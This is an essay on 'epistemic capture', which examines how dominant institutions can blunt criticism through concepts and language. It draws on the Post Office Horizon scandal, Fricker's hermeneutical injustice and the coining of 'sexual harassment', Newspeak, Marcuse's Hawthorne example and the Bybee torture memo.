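# Epistemic capture: whether a dominant system can weaken people's ability to criticise it by shaping their concepts and language

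## What epistemic capture means

Epistemic capture is the alleged condition in which a powerful system weakens people's ability to criticise it by shaping their concepts, words and rewards. The system might be a government, an industry, a profession, a doctrine or a technology. Marxists, sociologists, philosophers and students of regulation have described similar conditions, mostly under other names. Alleging epistemic capture is easier than explaining exactly what has gone wrong when it occurs, and a case from the British Post Office helps to explain it.

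Around September 1999, the Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Postmasters ran branches under contract and were held responsible for money missing from their accounts. Horizon had bugs, some of which made it show losses when no cash was missing. The public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for almost the whole life of the original system.

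On 16 July 2001, the Post Office wrote to Alan Bates, a postmaster with an unexplained shortfall of £1,041, and asked for his proposals "to now make good the loss". The rest of this account comes from extracts from a 2019 High Court judgment in the papers of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Nobody explained the shortfall to Bates or even acknowledged his letters. The Post Office eventually wrote off the sum, and the judge was satisfied that it would not have done so if Bates had simply paid. It later ended his contract while he was still challenging Horizon.

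Once both parties accept the word "loss", they have agreed that money is missing, and all that remains to discuss is who lost it and how soon he can repay it. Bates doubted the figure itself. But in the Post Office's vocabulary, a bad balance meant that the postmaster was careless or a thief, and there was no term for a faulty ledger.

Epistemic capture occurs when a dominant system's influence on people's concepts, language or incentives causes them to lose the ability to criticise it. A dominant system is an institution, industry, regime, doctrine or technology with enough reach to shape how people talk and think about it. The ability to criticise it, or critical capacity, means being able to notice a fault in the system, put it into words and have others understand it. Bates kept his critical capacity and was one of about 555 claimants who took the Post Office to court and won, but many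 postmasters under the same pressure paid the money demanded of them.

### A phrase on loan from the study of regulation

No discipline has settled on a definition of epistemic capture. Most people who use the phrase are extending an older one, regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler gave that idea its classic form in 1971, arguing that industries as a rule acquire the regulation meant to govern them (quoted in the online economics magazine ProMarket). A later variant, cultural capture, works through shared outlook and status and does not require bribes.

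In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define regulatory capture narrowly. An industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it repeatedly turns the rules away from the public interest and towards its own. Merely benefiting from a rule does not count. Epistemic capture extends the idea from a regulator's decisions to the thinking of anyone who might object. The requirement of intent is hard to carry over, because doctrines and accounting terms have no intentions. Without that requirement, a claim of capture depends entirely on causation. People fail to complain for many reasons, including contentment, so whoever alleges capture has to show that the system's influence was the reason in that case.

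The closest thing to an established scholarly usage comes from work on the AI industry. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) treat epistemic capture as closely related to regulatory capture and divide it into academic capture, which is industry influence over research through funding, sponsorship and partnerships, and media capture, which covers efforts to sway news coverage and public debate. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the related term "hermeneutic capture" for cases where many large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) settle the meaning of a contested word in a way that favours certain groups' outlooks. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021) concerns a different problem, a knowledge system that loses its integrity. This need not weaken people's ability to criticise the system,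 since a doctor misled by a rigged drug trial may still know how to criticise a drug trial.

Birhane and colleagues credit their basic division to Shapiro (2012). In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro calls the concept of capture "elusive" and distinguishes two uses of it. People sometimes use it to describe who gets their way at an agency, and sometimes to accuse the agency of failing the public. A writer can therefore show that a group gets its way and treat this as proof that the agency has failed the public. The risk is worse with epistemic capture, because the writer can also dismiss anyone who disagrees by attributing their disagreement to capture.

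### What people lose, and how much of it

People's ability to criticise a system can fail at three points, and anyone who claims that capture has occurred should identify one of them. Classifying capture by where it happens, such as in universities or newsrooms, doesn't explain how it affects people.

A postmaster might lack the concept she needs to criticise a system. If it has never occurred to her that software can show a deficit that doesn't exist, she can feel that something is wrong but can't say what. Philosophers call one version of this problem hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make sense of their own experience because their group had too little part in making the shared concepts.

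Someone might have the concepts to criticise a system but stay silent to avoid the consequences of speaking. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, postmasters who were suspended and then reinstated usually accepted liability for the shortfall. The inquiry's chair also had little doubt that lawyers advised many defendants charged with false accounting to plead guilty to that charge, since a conviction for theft would probably have meant immediate prison.

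Or she might speak up and find that nobody can take in what she says. Postmasters began to complain about false data almost as soon as Horizon arrived, but the Post Office kept denying the problem. When it ended a postmaster's contract, local people tended to assume she had been dishonest, so blaming the computer sounded like a thief's excuse.

Horizon damaged these capacities unevenly. Postmasters had the concept of a software error throughout, but many became much less willing to voice it. For years, their main lack was a listener with authority who could recognise their complaint as a complaint.

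Claims of capture also differ in strength. The weakest is that the system makes criticism harder, so that a critic needs more nerve, evidence or explanation. A stronger claim is that criticism becomes rare, and the strongest is that it becomes impossible. Showing that criticism is harder only requires pointing to these added burdens, and there is little doubt that Horizon imposed them. Showing that it is rare requires a baseline, and no one knows how many complaints thousands of postmasters would have made if the Post Office had admitted early on that its system had bugs. A single counterexample refutes the claim that criticism is impossible, and in Horizon's case there were hundreds, with complaints that grew louder over the years and drew in Members of Parliament. Anyone who makes this last claim about their own society also contradicts it, because the claim is itself a criticism of the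 system.

Carpenter and Moss make a similar distinction about regulation. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of the rules, but the public is still better off with them than without them. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the rules or start again. They complain that observers diagnose strong capture on evidence that would barely support weak capture. Writers on epistemic capture risk the same mistake when they show that criticism has become harder but write as though it had become impossible.

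### Lukes's three dimensions of power

The theory behind epistemic capture goes back to *Power: A Radical View*, a short 1974 book by the political and social theorist Steven Lukes. Lukes held that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests, and he identified three "dimensions" in which this happens. The blog essay *Lukes on power* explains them with quotations. The Post Office provides an example of each.

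The most visible form of power is winning open conflicts. The political scientist Robert Dahl looked for this form when he studied the city of New Haven around 1960. He checked whose preferences prevailed in actual decisions and found that different groups won on different issues. Lee Castleton lost a conflict of this kind in *Post Office v. Castleton*, decided by Judge Havery in 2007. He told the court that he had covered an early discrepancy of about £1,100 with his own money. More discrepancies followed, and the Post Office sued him.

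People with power can also keep an issue off the agenda. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to Dahl in 1962 that a tally of decisions leaves out every grievance that never came up for a decision. For years, Horizon's reliability hardly came up for one. Bates's letters went unanswered. In each prosecution that relied on Horizon, the prosecuting authority asserted or implied that the data was wholly reliable, so the argument in court was about what the accused had done with the money.

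Lukes's own addition was the shaping of what people want and believe. Power at its most effective, he wrote, works "to prevent such conflict from arising in the first place". For example, a postmaster might look at the shortfall, conclude that she must have miscounted, pay, and be grateful to keep her branch. Dahl would find no open dispute in this case, and Bachrach and Baratz would find no hidden grievance.

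The inquiry's report records how many postmasters accepted liability, but not how many believed they owed the money. A woman may pay to save her business and still be furious about the demand. There is better evidence about what the neighbours believed. They do seem to have taken the end of a postmaster's contract as a sign of guilt.

There is also some evidence that the Post Office tried to soften its language. In 2013 its chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked her husband by email for a "non-emotive word for computer bugs, glitches, defects". He suggested "exception or anomaly", and the Post Office then started to call known defects "exceptions", according to the BBC's report *Post Office*. Vennells conceded to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that the right word would have been "bugs". This does not show that the softer language changed anyone's mind, and by 2013 the postmasters'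 campaign group had existed for four years.

Epistemic capture lies mostly in this last dimension. The fear that a successful lawsuit against one critic spreads among others may be capture, but winning the lawsuit is not. Keeping a complaint off the agenda counts as capture when it leaves the complainant with no one able to understand her. Lukes did not think the powerful had to intend these effects. The most disputed part of his account is its reliance on people's "real interests", which they may not recognise themselves.

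*Lukes on power* makes the more practical objection that Lukes says very little about the social mechanisms by which anyone gets such power. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, partly answers this objection for one case, the digital trade provisions in international trade agreements. In Li's ethnography, industry lobbyists took ideas that a circle of policymakers already shared and extended them into new ways of presenting the issue. Policymakers adopted these and wrote them into their research and law. By the end there was what Li calls "a veneer of consensus", and rival interests were no longer visible.

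Three older terms have related meanings. Ideology, in the critical sense, is a set of shared ideas and practices that helps keep an unjust or unequal arrangement in place. It often does so through everyday language. *Narratives That Limit the Possible* (2026), a paper on computing practice, draws on the linguist Norman Fairclough's point that such language can make particular assumptions seem like common sense. Hegemony, in the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's sense, is the rule of a dominant class by consent, when its ideas have spread through civil society until subordinate classes live by them. Interpretive resources, which philosophers call hermeneutical resources, are the shared concepts and words a community uses to make sense of experience.

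### Censorship, misinformation and persuasion

A censor who burns a letter keeps it from its reader, but the writer still knows what it said and is as able to criticise as before. *On Epistemic Domination* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a broader form of control, in which one party governs the evidence that another can reach. This control comes in degrees. Parents have a great deal of it and lose it as their children grow. Media figures have less where audiences can easily go elsewhere, and an authoritarian state has much more because it can both push its own material and shut out the rest. Controlling evidence is different from controlling concepts, since a person with full access to an archive may still lack the idea that would make sense of what she finds there. Birhane and colleagues use a wider definition of capture and count censorship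 as a form of media capture. On the narrower definition, censorship becomes capture when people stop writing such letters, because capture must weaken the ability to criticise and not only block the message.

Misinformation is false content, which a correction can in principle cure. A good part of the Horizon affair was misinformation or concealment, since some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that the system could show illusory losses. One way to tell misinformation from capture is to supply the missing fact and see whether criticism recovers. It will if people only lacked the fact, but if they have learned to treat the system's own reports as the measure of truth, they will dismiss the correction as a mistake. *Science and sanity*, an essay on the social side of knowledge, allows for this distinction by listing, among the things communities instil in their members, both purported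 facts and assumptions about what kinds of thing exist and which sources deserve belief.

Persuasion changes someone's mind about a claim but leaves her the means to change it back. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper about societies that do much of their talking through AI, is concerned instead with the shaping of the concepts and language people use to form beliefs. It adds that this shared repertoire can shrink even if everyone adopts the new wording freely, so capture can happen without force.

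Influence alone does not establish epistemic capture. Everyone learns language from others, and much of what people learn from powerful institutions makes them better critics of those institutions. A postmaster needs the idea of a balance to see that a balance is wrong, and she may well have learned it from the Post Office. Agreement with an institution is also weak evidence of capture. The legal scholar Lawrence Baxter, quoted by Shapiro, remarks that a result is not wrong just because a powerful group backs it. Capture concerns whether people could criticise a system if it were at fault. Most bank customers have never checked the bank's arithmetic, and that is ordinary trust. It would be capture if the bank's influence had left them unable to see an error or make anyone understand it.

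## When a complaint has no name

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the missing-concept problem its standard form in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. An epistemic injustice, in her sense, wrongs a person as a knower. Sometimes the person is unfairly disbelieved. *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?* (Catala, 2024) gives the example of a police officer who disbelieves a truthful witness because the witness is Black. Hermeneutical injustice arises earlier, when the speaker's society has no adequate concept for what happened to her.

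Fricker's explanation begins with who makes shared concepts. Much of that work happens in universities, courts and businesses, and some groups have had little part in it. Fricker calls the members of such a group "hermeneutically marginalized" (definition reproduced in Concept Cartography's *hermeneutical marginalization*). People with influence find words for their own experiences, so much of what happens to everyone else has no name. A member of the excluded group suffers the injustice when she has one of these unnamed experiences. Part of her social experience is then "obscured from collective understanding owing to hermeneutical marginalization" (Fricker, quoted in Bartlett 2022, *Children and Marginalization*).

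The exclusion is essential to Fricker's account. A patient whose illness medicine has not yet identified also cannot explain what is wrong with her, but Fricker would call that bad luck. A gap can also disadvantage only one of the people it affects. In a society without the concept of sexual harassment, the harasser understands his conduct no better than his victim does. *Willful Hermeneutical Marginalization* explains that Fricker sees no injustice to him, since he has no need to make the experience understood. The harm does not have to be intended by anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes the prejudice behind it as structural, meaning that it lies in the society's concepts rather than in one hearer's mind.

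Hermeneutical injustice is epistemic capture only when a dominant system keeps a gap in shared concepts open, or covers it with a category of its own. A gap may also persist just because nobody with influence ever needed to fill it.

### Carmita Wood and "sexual harassment"

Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, a 44-year-old mother of four who worked as an administrative assistant to a professor at Cornell University. *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker, 2005) tells her story. Wood resigned after the stress of fending off the professor's sexual advances made her physically ill. Cornell had refused her a transfer, according to *Time*. New York State then denied her claim for unemployment benefits.

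In Fricker's version, Wood told the state that she had left for "personal reasons", because she had no better words. But *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), a press release that her supporters issued on 3 April 1975, reports that the state's Unemployment Service called her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". A New York appeal court used the same two words about another claimant that October, in *In re the Claim of Wohl* (1975), so they were probably a stock formula. Wood may also have called her reasons personal. But if the benefits system already had a category for complaints like hers that treated them as outside its concern, a lack of words was not her only obstacle.

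The new phrase came out of a course on women and work that Lin Farley had been teaching at Cornell since the autumn of 1974. There was little to read on the subject, so Farley asked her students to talk about their own jobs. She found that every woman in the room had quit or lost a job because of men's behaviour. Wood brought her story to Farley's office early the next year. "None of us had ever told anyone before," recalled Karen Sauvigné, who worked there with Farley and Susan Meyer. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for the problem. Blakemore reports that the group considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment".

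Wood's statement in the press release doesn't use the phrase. She lists pinching, rubbing, leering, squeezing and "immoral proposals", and calls such conditions "as intolerable as poor lighting, safety hazards or insufficient ventilation". So she could name the acts, say they were wrong and class them as a fault in the workplace, which is most of what the later concept contains. But she had been working with the activists by then, so the statement is poor evidence of what she could have told the benefits office some months earlier.

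One speaker at a meeting of about 275 women in Ithaca on 4 May 1975 said she hadn't known that other women had the same complaint. "I thought I was alone, you know, until I started this," she said, according to the transcript in Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975). A general term let the women count their separate stories about individual men as cases of the same problem. The organisers handed out questionnaires because nobody had any figures.

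Some of the other speakers fit Fricker's account better than Wood does. Connie Korbel, who worked in Cornell's personnel department, said she had realised during the opening speech that she could not remember a job without sexual harassment: "I'm suddenly aware of that, I didn't realize it." When a restaurant owner made passes at her on Friday nights, she had told herself that you can't blame a guy for trying. Louisa, who was eighteen, had left a job at a delicatessen where drunken students jeered at her, thinking only that the job made her "uptight".

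Kate Harps, a secretary, had complained years earlier. Her boss began finding fault with her typing and her clothes after she stopped dating him, and she took the matter to his superior, an ombudsman and a dean. The ombudsman and the dean advised everyone to act professionally. Cornell's director of personnel wanted to know only whether her boss was touching her. Harps could describe the facts clearly, yet she believed that the fault was her own "inability to cope".

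This testimony has weaknesses as evidence, because the organisers had worked closely with the main speakers beforehand and women who come to a meeting about harassment are likely to describe their past in those terms. Still, Korbel and Harps both reported that they had come to understand long-remembered events differently, as Fricker's theory predicts.

Having a name for the complaint did not guarantee that people would take it seriously. The day leaflets for the meeting reached one local factory, the men there shouted "That's sexual harassment!" whenever anybody did anything, and laughed. Wood (1975), in *Woman Alone*, wrote that people she had trusted thought she had made the whole thing up, and that one prospective employer would not hire anyone involved in such a controversy. But the phrase spread quickly. Farley used it in testimony to New York City's Human Rights Commission that April,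 as WFAE's *The Woman Who Popularized The Term 'Sexual Harassment'* (2017) recounts. In August, more than a dozen newspapers carried Nemy's article *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work*.

### Concepts that other people refuse

Rebecca Mason, Gaile Pohlhaus and Kristie Dotson think Fricker underestimates the people she writes about. They argue that marginalised groups often understand their own experience well enough, and that the failure lies with those who hear them. Pohlhaus calls this failure wilful hermeneutical ignorance. Members of a dominant group could learn the concepts that marginalised groups have worked out, but they refuse, and the refusal suits them because those concepts would show them advantages they owe to injustice.

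Dotson calls the resulting harm to the speaker contributory injustice. The speaker has and uses a concept that fits, but her hearers stick to a poorer stock of ideas, so she cannot add to what the community knows. Catala gives heteronormativity as an example of such a concept. In *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, Medina (2013) likewise argues for a pluralistic account of hermeneutical injustice, which allows that a person can be fluent in one setting and unintelligible in another.

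The early lawsuits support these critics. In the early 1970s, women whose bosses had fired them for refusing sexual advances began to sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans race and sex discrimination in employment. A federal court in Washington ruled against Paulette Barnes in August 1974, the year before the women in Ithaca settled on their phrase. Baker points out that Barnes and two of the other five women in the leading cases were African American. Barnes and Diane Williams worked at federal agencies that dealt with race discrimination, and the three drew on the law of racial harassment to argue that a boss's sexual demands were discrimination too. They had a concept with legal precedents, but five of the six district courts rejected the argument, saying the problem was personal and isolated.

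Nora Berenstain has accused Fricker of hiding the part that Black feminists played in this history. The charge damages Fricker's choice of example more than her theory. A later definition, which Fricker wrote with Katharine Jenkins, covers anyone who cannot make an experience intelligible "to oneself and/or to others", so it includes a plaintiff who understands her case perfectly but cannot make others understand it.

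It is harder to say whether the judges were wilfully ignorant. A judge who understands an argument and rejects it may simply disagree, and an observer cannot easily tell disagreement from wilful ignorance. One sign of wilful ignorance is inconsistency. American courts had already accepted that racial harassment could violate Title VII, but most of these judges would not apply the same reasoning to sex. Even so, some of them may sincerely have believed that the statute did not cover sexual harassment. Appeal courts began to overturn their decisions in July 1977.

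O'Madagain (2019), in *Epistemic Injustice at the Conceptual Level*, proposes a different test, whether the refused concept is the better one. A hearer might refuse a concept by saying, in effect, "I see what you mean by that word, but it isn't how I think about things." This would be a fair answer if concepts were only labels, but O'Madagain argues that some concepts produce better beliefs than others, and that good beliefs are both likely to be true and informative. Generalisations are more likely to be true when a concept groups similar things, and more informative when it covers many things. Astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet in 2006 partly because they had found other bodies that it resembled much more than it resembled the remaining eight planets.

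"Sexual harassment" does well on this test. The women who spoke in Ithaca worked in restaurants, offices, a mail room and a college, and several described a man who turned against a woman's work after she refused him. Someone with only the concepts of flirting and bad manners would not have expected that pattern. The test is less decisive where people disagree about which similarities matter, as they often do with social and political concepts.

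### Surplus concepts

Adding concepts can also make a complaint harder to understand. Philosophers use "hermeneutical excess" for superfluous concepts that describe nothing real and blur a good concept people already have. In 2016 the philosopher Kelly Oliver drew attention to one such concept, "nonconsensual sex", which some American colleges had begun to use for sexual activity with an unconscious or semiconscious person. The term let them treat rape as a breach of the honour code, much like cheating. A student assaulted in this way knows the word "rape", as does everyone she talks to, but she now has to argue that it applies to her case. The Post Office's term "exceptions" was a similar addition, since people already had the word "bug".

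In these cases the dominant group has too large a part in making concepts, even though the complainant's group has not been shut out. This condition is called hermeneutical domination. Arianna Falbo describes a related problem, in which a flattering idea keeps people from applying an accurate one. For example, many people failed to call Brock Turner, the defendant in a well-known American case, a "rapist" because they saw him as a "golden boy".

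The idea of excess is easy to abuse. Its defenders also count "reverse racism" as a surplus concept, because they define racism as a structural disadvantage that white people do not face. Anyone who defines racism as racial hostility, whoever shows it, will think the phrase describes something real, so defenders must win the argument about the definition before they can call the concept surplus. They also reason that when a good concept already exists, a rival must serve dominant interests, but people coin redundant and muddled words for all sorts of reasons. As a remedy, they propose closer control over who may introduce new concepts, which a dominant system would be well placed to take over.

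### Third-order oppression and the quarrel over relativism

Dotson's most ambitious claim is about the standards people use to judge a complaint. Dotson defines epistemic oppression as persistent and unwarranted exclusion from producing knowledge, and distinguishes three orders of it. In the first, people apply decent standards unfairly, for instance by believing men more readily than women. In the second, the community lacks a concept the speaker needs. In third-order epistemic oppression, the community's whole way of acquiring knowledge is inadequate for some purpose, and its members cannot discover this with the tools it gives them.

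Dotson had earlier used "third-order" for contributory injustice. The 2014 version is more pessimistic, because even a hearer of good will may be stuck. Veigl (2025), in *A Common Denominator?*, explains that systems of knowledge are resilient in Dotson's account, meaning they absorb a great deal of disturbance without changing their structure. People inside them dismiss fundamental criticism as nonsensical, dangerous or ridiculous.

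Veigl describes two ways of doing this, using terms from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. "Monster-adjustment" redescribes an awkward case until it looks normal, and "exception-barring" sets it aside as a rarity. The women in Ithaca had encountered both. The ombudsman who told everyone to behave professionally had treated Harps's complaint of an abuse of power as friction between colleagues. Farley admitted that she would once have dismissed as isolated individuals a psychiatrist and a judge then in the news who had exploited women.

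Sexual harassment was nevertheless not a third-order case. The appeal courts recognised it within a few years, using a 1964 statute and ordinary evidence, so the legal system could already deal with it. Clear third-order cases are hard to find, and the definition makes this almost inevitable, because anyone who can point to the system's limits from inside it shows that they are not completely hidden.

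Epistemic relativists hold that a belief is justified only relative to some system of principles, and that there are several such systems and no neutral standard for ranking them. If all of a community's tools belong to its own system, it is unclear on what basis a critic could call that system inadequate. The philosopher Paul Boghossian treats feminist theories of knowledge as prime examples of the view that many ways of knowing are equally valid. Most feminist epistemologists reject the relativist label, although a few, including Natalie Ashton, have tried to reconcile feminist epistemology with relativism.

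Veigl, who is sympathetic to relativism, denies that every rejection of an unusual source of knowledge is oppression. In Veigl's view, a scientist who dismisses the Bible as evidence for the age of the earth does not oppress creationists, because the dismissal isn't based on who they are and many of them are highly privileged in other respects. This answer identifies who has less power without settling who is right about the age of the earth. Dotson's definition requires settling that too, since it counts only unwarranted exclusion as oppression. If warrant exists only relative to a system, creationists can also claim to be unwarrantedly excluded, by their own standards. A critic who wants to say more than that needs a standard that applies across systems, perhaps one like O'Madagain's. Third-order oppression therefore fits badly with thoroughgoing relativism and better with the modest view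 that people in different social positions notice different things.

Veigl also disputes Dotson's claim that this form of oppression is "irreducibly epistemic", meaning a product of the system of knowledge itself. In one of Veigl's examples, a landlady who is a chess grandmaster tells her tenant to beat her at chess or leave. A complete record of the moves would be accurate but would miss the point of what happened. On this view, the resilience comes from people, who decide case by case whether a complaint resembles those they have accepted before, so change can come from small groups with firm boundaries and looser rules of their own, such as social movements. Working Women United looks like such a group, though whether the conclusions of such groups deserve belief is a separate question.

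### Thought, words and hearing

Trystan Goetze sorts cases of hermeneutical injustice by the harm they do. The harm is cognitive when people fail to understand their own experience, and communicative when they understand it but cannot explain it to others. Fricker's original account is strongest on cognitive harm. Another of her examples is Wendy Sanford, who learned about postnatal depression from a women's group in the late 1960s and realised within 45 minutes that what she and her husband had blamed on her was a known condition. Sanford had not understood her experience before then, whereas Wood, at least by April 1975, understood most of hers but lacked a word that an official would have to recognise. It may not be possible, though, to separate understanding an experience from having a word for it.

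In wilful hermeneutical ignorance and contributory injustice, the speaker can form and express her complaint but does not get a proper hearing. Surplus concepts also mainly affect how listeners understand the complaint, because they lead listeners to misclassify it, but they affect the complainant's own understanding too if she accepts that classification. Third-order oppression prevents a proper hearing at a deeper level, by affecting what listeners count as a reason. A complainant who shares their standards may also be unable to form the complaint herself.

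To show that someone lacked a thought, an investigator needs evidence that her understanding of events she already remembered has changed, as with Korbel. Showing that she lacked a hearing instead requires evidence of a clear complaint that others failed to understand, as with Harps.

Lou Edelman, who also spoke in Ithaca, still had all three. She told her employer's personnel office that her boss in the mail room put his hands on her and had snapped her bra. The man she spoke to said it was very serious, but the next time they met, he warned her that she would be sued for slander or libel if she told anyone.

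## When the available words are narrowed or redefined

The women in Ithaca had to coin a term because the existing ones did not fit. A critic can also have the opposite problem, when the word she needs is in daily use but no longer expresses her criticism. The best-known account of how a government might cause this is fictional.

In the appendix to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Orwell sets out the principles of Newspeak, the official language of the one-party state of Oceania. The Party wants to make dissenting thoughts unthinkable, "at least so far as thought is dependent on words". It deletes some words, including "justice", "democracy" and "science". It keeps others but strips them of unwanted meanings, so "free" can still be used to say that a dog is "free from lice" but not to mean politically free. It replaces every word to do with liberty and equality with "crimethink", so a speaker can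 condemn all these ideas without distinguishing between them. Many of the new words also express approval or disapproval. "Goodthink" means orthodoxy, and "oldthink" always suggests wickedness.

In Orwell's Newspeak, a rebel who sensed that something was wrong could still say "Big Brother is ungood", but orthodox listeners would find this absurd and he would have no words to argue for it. He could also say "All mans are equal", but the sentence would mean that everyone is the same size, weight or strength, which is plainly false.

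The plan requires much more than a new dictionary, because anyone who knows standard English may remember what "equal" used to mean. In 1984 nobody yet speaks only Newspeak. The Party expects the change to take until about 2050, by which time it will have rewritten or destroyed the older literature and raised a generation that knows only Newspeak. Even then, success would depend on how far thought needs words, which psychologists have since studied by experiment.

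### Marcuse's closed universe of discourse

In *One-Dimensional Man*, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1964) argued that something similar was happening in societies without a Ministry of Truth. He called it "the closing of the universe of discourse". He held that critical thought has two dimensions, because it compares what exists with what could or should exist, and that public language was losing the second dimension.

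Marcuse called part of the problem abridgement. A concept normally covers more than its present examples, so someone with the concept of freedom can criticise a society that calls itself free for falling short of it. In abridged language, the word means only whatever currently goes by that name. Fixed word pairings help to narrow the meaning. In the West, Marcuse wrote, people heard "freedom" and similar words together with free enterprise, initiative, elections and the individual, while in the East they heard them with workers and peasants, building communism and the abolition of hostile classes. Anyone who used the words differently was considered wrong or accused of spreading propaganda. An American who asked whether factory workers were free at work would have seemed to be misusing the word.

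Abbreviations can have a similar effect. Someone who reads "North Atlantic Treaty Organization" might ask why Greece and Turkey are in it, but "NATO" doesn't prompt the question. Orwell made the same point about "Comintern", which suggests a tightly run organisation, whereas "Communist International" brings to mind barricades and the Paris Commune.

Marcuse was most struck by phrases that join opposites, such as "clean bomb". A 1960 newspaper advertisement offered a "Luxury Fall-Out Shelter", whose $1,000 model came with carpeting, Scrabble and a television. A protester who wants to say that preparing for nuclear war is monstrous has to compete with people who already discuss it cheerfully. Soviet language was blunter, because calling someone a "revisionist" already declared him guilty.

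Marcuse accepted that people might disbelieve the official language, or not care about it, and still act accordingly. He also admitted that people were resisting it with slang like "egghead" and "boob tube", and that slang had rarely been so inventive. These concessions weaken his argument as an account of how people lose the ability to criticise, because a woman who laughs at the shelter advertisement and buys the shelter anyway can still criticise it.

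### The worker whose wages were too low

His most detailed example comes from Western Electric's Hawthorne plant in Chicago. Research there began in 1924 with a study of how lighting affected output (Franke, 1978). Output generally rose whether the lights were brightened or dimmed, and it rose in the control group too (Brannigan and Zwerman, *The Real Hawthorne Effect*, 2001). The company and researchers from Harvard then interviewed the workers about their jobs. The standard report on the project, *Management and the Worker* (1939), by Fritz Roethlisberger of Harvard and William Dickson of Western Electric, has a chapter on complaints subtitled "Fact vs. Sentiment", according to Routledge.

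In the passages that Marcuse quotes, the researchers found many complaints vague, such as "the washrooms are unsanitary" or "rates are too low", and restated them as reports of particular situations. The washroom complaint became a statement that on a certain occasion a worker had found some dirt in a washbowl. The company then campaigned against spitting on the floor and put an attendant on constant duty.

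A man identified as B said that the piece rates on his job (the pay for each item he made) were too low. During the interview, the researchers learned that his wife was in hospital and that he was worried about the doctor's bills. They concluded that the "latent content" of his complaint was that, because of her illness, his earnings did not cover his present obligations.

This changes the subject from the rate to B's household. Everyone on the job earned the same rate, so his original complaint gave his workmates a reason to join him. The new version concerns nobody else, and a loan would settle it. Marcuse says B has changed from a worker with a grievance into a case of personal hardship.

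Either statement can also be true when the other is false. The rate might have been unfair even if B's wife had been well, and B might have been short of money even on an excellent rate. So the researchers replaced his claim with a different one instead of making it more precise. A precise version of his claim would compare his rate with the rates for similar work elsewhere, or with the cost of keeping a family. The women in Ithaca had moved the other way, from private troubles with individual bosses to a general complaint about work.

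A defender of the researchers could say that their approach led to cleaner washrooms. Managers can't do much about a complaint that washrooms are "unsanitary" until they know which washroom is meant and what is wrong with it, and an interviewer who ignored the hospital bills would have missed what was worrying B. Marcuse accepts most of this. "What is wrong with it? Nothing," he writes, provided one takes the existing society for granted. He even allows that B may have meant only what the researchers understood, but insists that B's words describe a general condition whatever B had in mind.

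That answer is awkward because Marcuse also changes what B said. B complained about the piece rates on his job, and the researchers narrowed this to a problem of one household. Marcuse instead analyses the complaint as "Wages are too low", a statement about wage-earners as a class.

Marcuse also predicts that once the bills are paid, B will agree that wages are generally high enough, but he cites no later interview with B. A car worker he quotes from another book could see a possible purpose for such research. The worker said that managements were studying "human relations" to find another way to stop the union, because they had failed to stop it on the picket line.

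### Examples without measurements

Marcuse applied the same argument to political science. Morris Janowitz and Dwaine Marvick set out to judge how democratic the 1952 American election was. They rejected as "unrealistic" the older idea that voters give their representatives clear instructions, and defined a democratic election as one in which parties compete vigorously. Marcuse objected that they had taken their standard from the system they were judging. They reported some manipulation, but with that definition they could not ask whether manipulation had produced the voters' consent. His criticism of the definition is fair, and anyone can check it by reading what Janowitz and Marvick wrote.

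His larger claim, that public language as a whole was closing, is much harder to check. He quotes headlines, advertisements and snippets of *Time* magazine, but doesn't count how common such language was. His models of open, critical language are the *Communist Manifesto*, Burke, Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill, and advertising from any decade would look shallow beside them. To show that language had closed, he would have needed to compare the newspapers of 1960 with those of, say, 1860, and find some sign that readers of the later ones had more trouble forming objections.

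*One-Dimensional Man* also became a bestseller, and student protesters took it up in the later 1960s. Marcuse could explain this, since he held that this kind of society absorbs opposition and displays it as proof of its tolerance. But if silence is evidence that discourse has closed, and protest is evidence that the system has absorbed its critics, nothing could count as evidence against his theory. B's case still supports the weaker claim that stock phrases and restated complaints make some criticisms harder to communicate, at least where his employer was concerned.

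### Definitions with authority behind them

The evidence is better when someone writes down a new definition. Shields's *Conceptual Domination* describes cases in which people use an institution's authority to impose a view of a concept because it serves their interests, whether or not the view is a good one.

Official American policy banned torture. In August 2002 Jay Bybee, an assistant attorney general, signed a memo that limited the definition of physical torture to pain as intense as that of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". The ban stayed in place, but on this reading it no longer covered waterboarding. The legal scholar David Luban later told Congress that the memo omitted *United States v. Lee*, in which a court had upheld the convictions of law officers who waterboarded prisoners, and that any lawyer could have found the case in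 seconds.

Bybee maintained that he had analysed the law in good faith. Shields replies that people are often wrong about their own motives, and looks at conduct instead. Signs of a self-interested redefinition include strikingly bad reasoning, a refusal to face qualified critics, and the use of official power to settle the question in private. None of these is conclusive, since an honest person can also reason badly.

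The other case is a bill introduced in Congress in 2017 and presented as a ban on pyramid schemes. Lobbyists for multi-level marketing companies, whose sellers also earn money by recruiting more sellers, helped draft it. Courts had treated a company as a pyramid scheme if it sold its products only to its own recruits. The bill defined a pyramid scheme by its lack of sales to "ultimate users", which sounds strict, but it counted recruits as ultimate users. Peter Vander Nat, an expert on the industry, warned that the bill would leave the government with almost no power to prosecute such schemes.

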